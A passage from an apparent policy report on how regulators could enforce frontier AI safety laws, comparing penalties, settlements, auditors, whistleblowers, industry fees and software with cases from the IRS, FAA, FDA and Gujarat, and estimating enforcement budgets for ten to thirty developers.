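Agencies hesitate to use very severe penalties because such penalties often hurt people who did nothing wrong. If the IRS revoked a hospital's tax exemption, for example, patients could lose services. A severe penalty also gives the target a strong reason to fight in court, where a judge may demand more proof before upholding it. Targets know this, so they take the threat less seriously.

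The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market is probably in this category. Thousands of businesses may have built products on the model, and they would complain to their governments within hours. Suppose withdrawal would cost a developer 5 billion, but it thinks the Commission would order this after only one in a hundred serious breaches. The threat is then worth 50 million. A fine of 300 million that the Commission imposes half the time is worth 150 million, three times as much. (These odds are invented. After a disaster that killed people, withdrawal would become much more likely.)

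A flat schedule of very harsh penalties would also fail to discourage worse violations. If a company faced withdrawal of its model for either a late report or a faked test, it would have no reason to stop at the late report. Lesser violations therefore need lighter penalties, which the European rules mostly allow. For example, the Commission can restrict a model without withdrawing it, perhaps by making the developer switch off a feature that lets the model run code on other people's computers.

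The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can be stricter because it acts before a drug has customers who would lose it. Patients still suffer if the FDA wrongly delays a good drug, but they are less likely to protest about a medicine they have never taken. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the FDA's effectiveness comes from controlling entry to the market, and that some technology firms have grown so large that ordinary penalties are "little more than a budget line".

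The FDA can also ban individuals from the industry, such as a researcher who falsified trial records. A ban severely punishes the person responsible without harming customers, so a regulator should find it easier to use than a recall. Neither Article 101 nor SB 53's penalty clause provides for such bans.

### Opponents who can outspend the agency

Even an ordinary penalty becomes expensive to impose when the other side has more lawyers. Companies also sometimes sue first. In December 2025, just before a California law on disclosing training data took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. xAI argued that the law destroys trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company may well believe this, but the state's lawyers had to defend the law before they could enforce it.

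#### The Church of Scientology

The most extreme example from charity oversight is the IRS's fight with the Church of Scientology. In 1967 the IRS revoked the tax exemption of the movement's main California church because it saw the church as a business that enriched the founder, L. Ron Hubbard. The dispute lasted 26 years. During the 1970s, church members infiltrated the IRS and other government offices and copied files. Courts later convicted eleven people, including Hubbard's wife.

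The IRS usually won in court. The Tax Court upheld the revocation in 1984, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that members could not deduct what they paid for the church's counseling and training sessions. Meanwhile, the church and its members kept filing lawsuits, more than 2,000 in all, though accounts of the total vary. Individual members brought most of them, and a government lawyer had to answer each one, however weak.

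Under an agreement reached in October 1993, the IRS recognized the main church and about 150 related organizations as tax-exempt. The church paid $12.5 million and dropped its suits, and the IRS ended its audits. The church also had to set up a committee to report on its compliance, and certain misuses of money could bring penalties of up to $50 million. Members could now deduct the payments that the Supreme Court had ruled were not deductible. The IRS kept the agreement secret, but The Wall Street Journal published the text in 1997.

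The reason for the reversal is still disputed. The New York Times reported in 1997 that the church's lawyers had hired private investigators to look into the lives of IRS officials. It also found that the commissioner, after meeting the church's leader in 1991, had set up a special committee to negotiate outside normal procedures. According to the newspaper, the IRS told staff reviewing the result not to consider the substantive questions. The IRS replied that the church's tactics had made no difference and that it had relied on the large amount of information the church supplied. The church defended its use of investigators as a response to misconduct by the agency.

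The IRS had been winning in court but gave up most of what it had won, and it did so through an unusual procedure, so the burden of continuing the fight probably played a large part. The church may also really have changed by 1993. It is harder to judge whether $12.5 million was too little, because the public has never learned how much the IRS could have collected.

#### Microsoft

The IRS's dispute with Microsoft involved nothing like this, yet it has taken about two decades. It concerns transfer pricing, the prices that parts of the same company charge each other. If an American parent sells software rights worth $5 billion to its subsidiary in a low-tax place for $1 billion, $4 billion of value escapes American tax. The hard part is proving what the rights were worth, since nobody else was bidding for them.

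The IRS thought Microsoft had shifted too much profit to subsidiaries in places such as Puerto Rico. In 2014 it hired a private law firm for about $2.2 million to help with the examination. Microsoft objected in court that private lawyers should not conduct a tax examination. In 2015 a judge ordered the company to comply with the IRS's demands, but the two sides were still arguing over particular documents in 2020. By then Congress had restricted the role of outside lawyers in IRS examinations.

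In September 2023 the IRS finally proposed to bill Microsoft $28.9 billion, plus penalties and interest, for the years 2004 to 2013. Microsoft rejected the bill and took the case to the agency's appeals office, a process it expected to take several more years. Honest experts can disagree widely about what software rights are worth, so the size of the bill doesn't show that Microsoft was wrong. But a case like this can be worth pursuing for 20 years, since even a partial win would cover the Treasury's costs many times over and interest makes up for some of the delay.

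AI safety cases have neither advantage. A ruling in 2045 about a model released in 2026 would come too late to protect anyone, and a safety regulator usually can't pay its staff out of the fines it wins. The fight over the private law firm also shows a risk for agencies that plan to rely on outside experts. If a developer can delay their appointment in court, or persuade a legislature to limit it, the agency would have only its own staff.

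The AI Office has about 71 people in its two enforcement units. A lawsuit that occupied 15 of them for three years would take up a fifth of that staff, and every other developer would know it. Article 101 gives the company several chances to slow the case down. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before it can impose a fine, and the Court of Justice can then cancel or reduce the fine. The court can also increase it, which should discourage a few appeals meant only to gain time.

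### Settling for binding commitments

A small regulator will settle most of its cases. In the EU, the Commission does this by accepting binding commitments from the developer, so it does not have to establish intent. A commitment can also make the next case easier, because a precise promise is simpler to enforce than a general duty to manage risk.

Lawfare compares these commitments to those in EU competition law, where a Microsoft case is a useful precedent. In 2009 the company settled the case by promising to show European Windows users a screen for choosing a web browser. From May 2011 to July 2012 the screen was missing for about 15 million people, which Microsoft blamed on a technical error. The Commission fined the company €561 million in 2013 without having to prove the original competition case, because Microsoft admitted breaking its promise.

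That case also shows how weakly an agency may monitor a settlement. The screen was missing for 14 months while the Commission relied on Microsoft's own reports, even though anyone who installed the software could have noticed. Most AI safety commitments would concern tests and monitoring inside the company, where customers can't see them. The Commission would need regular access to logs, or an outside monitor with that access, to learn that a developer had stopped meeting its commitments.

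The larger risk is that the regulator settles for too little. A company that expects a 50% chance of losing in court and paying 300 million should accept commitments that cost it up to about 150 million plus its legal fees. If it knows that the agency's only two litigation teams are already busy, it has little reason to fear a lawsuit and will offer much less. Swamping can therefore weaken settlements as well as fines. Lawfare warns that if the first dialogues with developers produce only vague assurances, the rest of the industry will conclude that the AI Office doesn't want a confrontation.

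Commitments should be specific enough to check. "We will strengthen our monitoring" is almost impossible to break, whereas it is easy to check whether a company alerts a human within an hour whenever a test agent reaches the internet and sends the AI Office the alert records each month. The text should also state the penalty for breaking the commitment. Article 101 tells the Commission to take a company's commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine, but does not list breaking one as a separate ground for fining. It does allow a fine for ignoring a measure that the Commission "requested", and the Commission would presumably argue that this covers binding commitments too, but it would be better off settling the question in its first agreement than leaving it to a court.

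Settlements should be public, with trade secrets removed. Other developers can then see what the regulator expects of them, so one case can influence the whole industry with almost no extra work for the regulator. Publication would also make it harder for a tired agency to give away too much. In the Scientology case, the public learned what the IRS had agreed to only four years later, through a leak.

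## Ways to get more enforcement from the same staff

A published settlement can influence a whole industry, but someone first has to find the violation. An agency with too few people to do that can use private auditors, get evidence from company insiders, share files with other agencies or use software to review some of the documents. It can also charge the industry fees to pay for more staff. Governments have tried all of these in other fields, with very mixed results.

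### Private auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on private auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, whose pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 factories. Since 1996, many of the most polluting ones have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. Auditors need recertification every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these rules, nobody trusted the results, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

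In 2009 the researchers and the regulator changed the audit system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each plant in that half an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the roughly 24,000 that other plants reported paying. Technicians from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

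Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false readings by 80 percent, to roughly 6 percent. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

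The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the repeat visits. Without the repeat visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

The method would suit some AI audits better than others. Just as a second technician can measure the same chimney ten days later, a regulator could rerun a developer's automated test if it had the same version of the model. A regulator with enough staff to repeat 20 tests a year could check the work of auditors who run 100. But repeating a badly designed test gives the same bad result, and honest experts may disagree about the design. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms available in the first year. If only three or four firms can audit a frontier developer, and some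 of them already work for it, assigning them at random won't make audits much more independent.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

For more than 50 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf while they stay on the company payroll. One advantage is that Boeing's engineers know a new Boeing plane better than any official could. US airlines also had an excellent safety record under this system, with one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

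The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing over time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing had 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, new flight-control software, but later delegated those too. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

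About 45 FAA employees, only six of them senior engineers, oversaw some 1,500 Boeing representatives. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". Several had raised safety concerns within Boeing but not with the FAA, because no rule required them to. Communication between the representatives and the FAA's specialists also went through Boeing's managers. The FAA had accepted this partly so that its staff would have fewer questions to answer, but it cut them off from the information they most needed.

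Delegation can fail badly even when everyone follows the procedure. The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* similarly found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The FAA has since tried a better way of deciding when to trust Boeing. From September 2025, its inspectors and Boeing's took weekly turns doing the final safety checks on new planes. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the agency let Boeing certify all its 737 MAX and 787 planes again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). An AI regulator could copy this test cheaply. However, Boeing knew about the comparison, so the results are weaker evidence of how carefully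 it will work once the comparison ends. Checking a finished plane against an approved design is also much easier than judging a new design, which is where the 737 MAX went wrong.

### Licensed verifiers for AI

Frontier developers already run most of the safety tests on their own models, so a regulator that accepted their results would repeat the FAA's mistake with fewer rules. The most popular alternative in 2026 is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to check AI companies. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, an organization that promotes IVOs, describes a system in which government sets the safety outcomes and licensed verifiers compete for the work. Fathom notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are beginning to support the idea.

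The competition is worrying because a developer that chooses its own verifier may care more about price and leniency than skill. Gujarat's competitive audit market supplied plants with cheap, favorable reports. Competition would be useful if verifiers competed on skill.

Several states have begun to act on this idea. Virginia ordered a study in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature then passed a voluntary pilot program, which Fathom welcomed. California went further in September. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that one new law creates a framework for IVOs and another creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. California is supposed to certify verifiers by 2028, so judging the results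 will take some time.

The most detailed federal proposal is Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. The Commerce Department would license verifiers to assess developers that had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the previous three years. A verifier would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the industry. It would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

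That last rule gives verifiers a good reason not to be lenient, though they could also protect themselves by listing every problem they can think of. Proving that a verifier was wrong is a harder problem. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, and people will keep disagreeing about both. The IRS faces a somewhat similar problem when it judges whether a hospital benefits its community enough.

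The bill also requires a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and this requirement extends to somewhat smaller companies. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. But the developer would hire the auditor, which was the central weakness in Gujarat. It would be fairly easy to amend the bill so that the Commerce Department chose the auditor instead.

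Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. The board's inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence for 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but it is still disappointing after two decades of inspections.

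Auditors' independence also depends on who pays for computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models. OpenAI covered this with credits, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is about three times what the IRS's Exempt Organizations function spends per employee in a year. A central fund for AI auditors would have to cover such bills, or the company under investigation could limit how much the auditors read.

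Bad audits can be worse than none if they give companies an excuse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system might protect AI companies more than people. For example, a certificate that shields a developer from lawsuits benefits the developer even if nobody examined its models closely.

Regulators can divide audit work with private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly American, and recommends that public bodies do the most sensitive model tests themselves. Private firms could review governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model. The paper did not measure which systems work best. It also lists aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, which is hard to reconcile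 with the 79 tasks that the FAA left to Boeing. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, even with private help.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who sat in the meeting where managers decided to hide a test result can tell a regulator in an hour what an investigator might need months to infer from documents. Whistleblowers therefore probably provide evidence of intent for less staff time than any other source. They can also tell investigators which of a thousand logs to read.

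Tips still take staff time to investigate, however. The Senate Commerce Committee began hearing from aviation whistleblowers in April 2019, and its staff spent the next 20 months investigating what they reported. The first tips arrived weeks after the second 737 MAX crash, too late to help prevent it. Some tips are also mistaken or come from people with a grudge, and an agency has to spend time on those too.

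Under a 2006 law, the IRS must pay an informant in a large case, generally one with more than $2 million in dispute, between 15 and 30 percent of what it collects because of the information. The program has brought in more than $7 billion and paid out over $1 billion. But informants in these cases have recently waited around ten years for their money, because the IRS can't pay until the taxpayer has run out of appeals and chances to claim a refund. Examiners can use the information at once, but the wait must discourage some people from coming forward.

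The program works much less well for charities. For the founder overpaid by $100,000 in the earlier example, an award of 30 percent of the tax would be only $7,500. Revoking a charity's exemption may bring in little or nothing. An award scheme under SB 53 would have the same problem, because 30 percent of the maximum penalty is $300,000, well under a year's pay for some of the technical staff who would be risking their careers. The EU's fines are large enough to fund generous awards, but neither SB 53 nor the EU law offers any.

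SB 53 relies on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. Employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees don't get these protections. California's general whistleblower law covers them if they report a suspected violation, so the gap matters most when they see something dangerous that breaks no law.

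The EU AI Office opened its whistleblower channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send follow-up questions through the same encrypted system. The EU's rules against retaliation have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. Many of the people with the most to report work in San Francisco, and these rules will reassure them less.

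Automation may gradually make whistleblowers less useful, because staff will know less about how the tests work. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, where "led" means that the AI did most of a task while a person supervised. Companies will still need people to decide what to publish, so insiders should be able to expose deliberate lies for longer than they can expose careless testing.

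### Charging the industry for oversight

Fees from industry can pay for staff who find violations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, through annual fees and hourly charges of around $300 for reviewing their applications. Drug companies pay the FDA more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application with clinical data. For AI regulators, Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of industry fees and public money.

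The usual worry about fees is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay it, but how much this matters depends on how the fees are designed. A nuclear plant can't reduce its yearly charge by finding a friendlier inspector, and Congress still decides how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may spend. The FDA is more exposed, because Congress has to renew its drug fees every five years and the agency first negotiates performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for reviewing drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although the FDA disputed their data. The deadlines may well have helped patients by getting good drugs to them sooner, but they show how an industry can influence the oversight it pays for.

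A fee is useful to a regulator only if the law lets it keep the money. In 1969 Congress put a tax on the investment income of private foundations, partly to pay for supervising tax-exempt organizations. But the money goes into the government's general account, and the tax brings in far more than the IRS spends on that supervision.

The EU could help fund AI supervision with a fee like the one in the Digital Services Act, which charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income each year toward the cost of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission fixed this. As passed in 2024, the AI Act did not include a similar charge for developers of general-purpose models.

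AI companies should be able to afford such a fee easily, since 0.01% of a 20 billion turnover is 2 million a year. But so few companies would pay it that a regulator could lose much of its income if one large developer failed or left the market, so it would need some public money as a backup. Fees also wouldn't remove the AI Office's limits on pay and nationality.

### Sharing files between enforcers

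American states also oversee charities, usually through their attorneys general. A survey published in 2016 by researchers at the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School found that the states had about 355 full-time staff for this in total. Together with the IRS function's 868 employees in 2025, that would be one official for roughly every 1,550 entities. Even combined, the staff is small, so it is especially wasteful for the IRS and the states to duplicate each other's work.

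Tax privacy law makes it difficult for the IRS and state charity regulators to cooperate. Since 2006 the IRS has been able to tell state regulators when it plans to deny or revoke a charity's tax-exempt status, but only if the state asks in writing and follows strict federal rules for protecting the information. Officials who disclose it improperly can go to prison. Few state regulators signed up. States can share their own files with the IRS much more freely, but the IRS often can't tell them what it did with the files, and state officials who never hear back have little reason to keep sending cases.

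AI enforcers have more to gain from sharing because some have strong legal powers and others have technical staff. Sharing also takes little extra work and can expose lies. For example, the Commission could compare OpenAI's answer about how many incidents it had with the figure of more than 80 in California's complaint. Both counts would have to use the same definition of an incident, so governments have a good reason to agree on one.

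The *FRONTIER Act* would let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals from the federal government. The IRS's experience suggests that writing this sharing into the law from the start is much easier than adding exceptions to a secrecy rule later. Companies may volunteer less to a friendly institute if they expect it to pass everything to a prosecutor, but sharing only what the law already compels them to report avoids most of that problem.

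### Software that reads for the regulator

Software helps most when an agency has more records than its staff can read. In 2023 the IRS used AI to help choose 75 of the largest American partnerships for examination, with average assets of more than $10 billion each. Their returns are so complicated that a person could spend weeks deciding whether one was suspicious. The Treasury Department credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in check fraud in fiscal 2024.

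Some officials hoped that technology would make up for staff cuts. The IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that May that better technology and the AI boom would help with collections. But the IRS still needs staff to maintain the software and examine the returns it selects. The cuts could also keep the IRS from evaluating these tools, because it promised to check whether its models choose better cases only if staffing allowed. Without that check, it could keep using a bad model for years.

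A model trained on an agency's past findings is likely to miss the kinds of violators that the agency missed. In an invented example, an agency examines 40 careless organizations and 10 deceptive ones, and catches 30 of the careless but only one of the deceptive. The training data then label the nine successful liars as compliant. A model trained on these data will flag messy records and may even treat very tidy ones as a sign of honesty. The old IRS scoring model also tended to single out disorganized treasurers, but at least people could read its queries. The agency can correct some of this bias by training on the results of deep, randomly chosen examinations, and by planting fake cases, as TIGTA did with its five invented organizations.

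For AI regulators, a more promising use is to compare records. An AI model could check every claim in a developer's safety report against its test logs and internal messages, and list the contradictions for a person to review. This wouldn't require examples of past violations, but it would require access to the logs. The regulator would also often be using a model made by one of the companies it oversees, and a deceptive developer with the same model could run its own documents through it first and fix whatever it flagged. The regulator should therefore use models from more than one company and get some of the records from someone other than the developer.

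### Which methods find which problems

The list below starts with the methods that help most against deception. The ranking rests on judgment as much as evidence, because only the Gujarat trial tested one of them with a proper control group.

| Method | Incompetence | Negligence | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Weak, since staff may not notice the mistake | Good | Very good |
| Auditors whom the regulator assigns, pays and rechecks | Very good | Very good | Good for results that someone can measure again |
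| Sharing files between enforcers | Weak | Fair | Good if the company has told different stories |
| Software | Good | Good | Fair with internal records, poor without them |
| Auditors whom the developer chooses | Good | Fair | Poor |
| The developer's own staff acting for the regulator | Good | Poor | Very poor |

Fees are missing from the table because their effect depends on how the regulator spends them. The bottom two methods would still save a regulator some work, since a well-meaning company will fix the mistakes its auditor or its own staff find. But it would be wrong to treat the auditor's or staff's approval as evidence that the company is honest.

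Whistleblowers are the best way to detect deception, but a regulator can't control when they come forward, and at a company where employees are loyal or frightened, none may ever do so. Assigned auditors visit every company, but they check only part of its work and may check the wrong part. The two methods work well together because a whistleblower can tell the regulator which test to have an auditor repeat.

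## What a realistic budget would buy

Whistleblower channels, assigned auditors and software all cost money, but the IRS is a poor guide to how much an AI regulator would need. The IRS oversees millions of charities and other exempt organizations, most of which never meet an examiner. Current AI safety laws apply to perhaps ten to thirty developers, so a regulator could visit each one every year and would have less trouble choosing cases. The IRS's Exempt Organizations function had a 2025 budget of $117.5 million, or about $62 per organization. The same budget spread over ten companies would provide $11.75 million for each.

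This is a strong objection to the comparison, but covering every company is worth little if the regulator can't find out much about each one. The IRS, for example, reviews nearly every charitable hospital on schedule, but so briefly that very few reviews now lead to an examination. An AI regulator could easily end up the same way, with a file on every developer but little idea which files are accurate.

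### How many developers there are to watch

No government publishes a list of the companies its AI safety law covers, and the laws set different thresholds. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the law's full duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, and smaller frontier developers publish a more limited report. The EU presumes that a model is in its most demanding category at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as their number of users.

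The research group Epoch AI found 33 models above the EU's computing power threshold in a list that runs to mid-2025. They came from 12 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. Another 22 models might have been above it. Many companies don't disclose how much computing power they use, so Epoch AI estimated some of the figures from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator working from outside the companies would have the same difficulty. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, so the list of companies to watch depends partly on what those companies report.

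Other counts give a similar range. Five companies have agreements with the US government's CAISI to test their models before release, and 20 signed the voluntary safety commitments that governments negotiated in Seoul in 2024, according to CSIS. The Commission has sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a narrow law would cover about 10 developers and a broad one about 30.

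### What the audits would cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate the price of audits at their four assurance levels (AALs), "with very high uncertainty". An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits require continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year per company. The table uses $5 million for these.

| Yearly cost of audits | 10 developers, 1 release each | 10 developers, 4 releases each | 30 developers, 1 release each | 30 developers, 4 releases each |
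|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 for every release | $3–6 million | $12–24 million | $9–18 million | $36–72 million |
| AAL-2 for every release | $10 million or more | $40 million or more | $30 million or more | $120 million or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4, continuous | $50 million | $50 million | $150 million | $150 million |

Auditing four releases a year at AAL-2 costs nearly as much as continuous monitoring. Much of an AAL-2 audit covers the company's general practices, which don't change with every model. Repeating the full audit for each release would therefore waste auditors' time. A sensible regulator would commission one AAL-2 audit of each company a year and lighter checks of its other releases.

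The prices for the top two levels are the least reliable because Brundage and colleagues give a single range for both, although AAL-4 must cost much more than AAL-3. The prices for the lower levels may also be out of date. METR's six-day visit to OpenAI used $400,000 worth of computing, which would take up most of the budget for an AAL-1 audit, even before staff pay. Automation should make some of the work cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

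### Adding the government's own costs

Besides the auditors' fees, the budget has to cover staff who can choose the auditors, repeat some of their tests and take a company to court. The estimate below assumes that technical staff cost $400,000 each, including benefits and office space. That is far more than the EU AI Office advertises, but many of these people could earn much more at a leading AI company.

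| Yearly cost | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| One AAL-2 audit of each developer, at $1 million | $10.0 million | $30.0 million |
| AAL-1 audits of three more releases each, at $450,000 | $13.5 million | $40.5 million |
| Technical staff (40 or 80 people) | $16.0 million | $32.0 million |
| Lawyers, investigators and support staff (20 or 40 people at $250,000) | $5.0 million | $10.0 million |
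| Computing for the regulator's own investigations | $8.0 million | $24.0 million |
| Outside lawyers and expert witnesses | $5.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Total | $57.5 million | $146.5 million |

The computing line would pay for two investigations on the scale of METR's for each developer every year. The $5 million in the last line is a guess, though it is a little over twice what the IRS paid the private law firm that helped it examine Microsoft.

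Watching ten developers would therefore cost about half as much as the IRS's Exempt Organizations function, and watching 30 would cost a quarter more than that function. If AAL-3 audits were available and replaced those in the table, the totals would rise to $84 million for ten developers and $226 million for 30. The estimate is most sensitive to the price of an AAL-2 audit, because "$1 million or more" has no upper limit. At $3 million each, the total for ten developers would be $77.5 million. Even so, an agency that could investigate every leading developer in some depth would probably cost less than the IRS spends on overseeing charities.

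California expected to spend much less. When SB 53 was before the legislature, the state's Department of Justice estimated that enforcement would cost about $2 million a year (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025). That would pay for eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants. The department said it would need extra funding even for this. Under that version of the bill, the department would review incident reports and, from 2030, summaries of yearly audits. Legislators later moved the reports to another office and dropped the audits, but the Senate's September analysis repeated the $2 million figure, and the bill contained no appropriation.

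For $2 million, California could buy two AAL-2 audits a year, but only if it spent nothing on staff. Eight people are probably enough to check that companies have published the required documents and to pursue an obvious violation. None of the eight positions is for testing AI models, so the state would have to rely on its consultants to judge whether a developer's test was any good.

### An earlier estimate of the staff

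In 2024, Stein and colleagues published an early estimate of hundreds of public employees, which they reached in two ways. First, they counted the officials doing similar work in other industries and divided each count by the industry's revenue. American aviation had 1,822 such officials, or 28.92 for every $1 billion of revenue. They then multiplied these ratios by the revenue of the American advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. The last column of the table below repeats the calculation for an industry ten times that size.

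| Industry used for comparison | Officials per $1 billion of revenue | AI officials at $25 billion | AI officials at $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 6.54 | 164 | 1,635 |
| Aviation | 28.92 | 723 | 7,230 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 66.67 | 1,667 | 16,668 |

Sizing a regulator by its industry's revenue doesn't work for AI, where revenue has multiplied since 2024. If the same dozen companies sell ten times as many subscriptions, the regulator doesn't need ten times as many people. Audit work depends much more on how many developers there are, how often they release models and how hard the models are to test. Revenue may be a better guide in aviation, where more sales usually mean more planes to inspect.

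The nuclear ratio is weakly supported. Stein and colleagues had to guess the size of the American market for protecting nuclear plants from hackers, which they put at $0.36 billion, and estimated that 36 officials do the auditing. Those two numbers give 100 officials per $1 billion, not 66.67. They describe their figures as rough first approximations and acknowledge that an industry's size doesn't necessarily match its need for audits.

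The second method has held up better because it adds up the work each task requires. Eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits estimated how many people each part of an audit would take. For a high-risk model, they thought each of four kinds of testing could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. These included having weapons experts probe the model for dangerous knowledge and studying how people behave when they use it. Together, the four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model.

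For ten developers, that comes to between 33 and 333 full-time staff if each has one release a year, and between 133 and 1,333 if each has four. The $57.5 million budget would pay for 60 government staff and, if auditors also cost $400,000 a year each, about 59 auditors. That total of roughly 120 people is within the range for one release a year but just below the range for four. The budget may well be too small if every release needs a full set of new tests, but it is more realistic if most releases are modest updates.

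### Three budgets compared

The next table shows what a regulator overseeing ten developers could achieve with different budgets, assuming that the law gives it access to company records. Getting the staff in place could take a couple of years, and the times in the table start after that. The times are estimates based on judgment, since no regulator has tried any of this for long.

| Yearly budget | Incompetent developer | Negligent developer | Deceptive developer | What remains unseen |
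|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $10 million | Finds many wrong test results within a few months of an audited release | Notices some missing tests, but can rarely show why they are missing | Finds out mainly from whistleblowers or after an accident | Most releases, models used only inside the company, and how it makes decisions |
| About $50 million | Finds most serious mistakes within months | Finds most cases in the areas it samples, usually within a year | Catches clumsy lies, and can pursue one or two good tips a year | Systems outside the sample and carefully altered records |
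| About $200 million | Finds most serious mistakes within weeks | Finds most cases within months | Could find most concealment after several years of monitoring, if AAL-3 works | Tampering with the monitoring itself and computing power the company has hidden |

With $10 million, the regulator could spend $4.5 million on one AAL-1 audit of each developer and employ ten technical people and six others. Its staff would know the companies reasonably well and could stop some bad releases. But a single lawsuit would take up most of their time, and they would usually have to accept a company's explanation for a wrong result.

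The $50 million agency would have 35 technical staff and 20 others, somewhat fewer than the EU AI Office has in its two enforcement units. It could pay for an AAL-2 audit of every company, AAL-1 audits of two more releases per company, $8 million of computing and $4 million of outside legal help. The extra $40 million would mostly buy the ability to tell incompetence from negligence, because auditors could see when a test ended and who approved the launch. This is probably the best value of the three, because incompetence and negligence are likely to be the most common failures and the regulator could start on them with existing methods.

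The same agency could improve its chances of catching deception by dropping ten of its 20 lighter audits. That would free $4.5 million a year for a much longer investigation of one company, chosen at random. Each developer would face a one in ten chance of having auditors look through far more of its logs than usual. But some releases would then get no outside test.

At $200 million, most of the additional money would go toward catching developers who deceive the regulator. The agency could spend $50 million on continuous monitoring, $60.5 million on 120 technical staff and 50 others, $40 million on computing, and $15 million on outside legal help. That would leave $34.5 million for research into better auditing methods. Nobody knows how many developers lie, so it is hard to say whether this would be worth four times the middle budget. If it exposed a developer hiding evidence that its model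 could help start a pandemic, $200 million would look cheap. But a new agency couldn't spend that much well in its first few years.

### What more money can't fix

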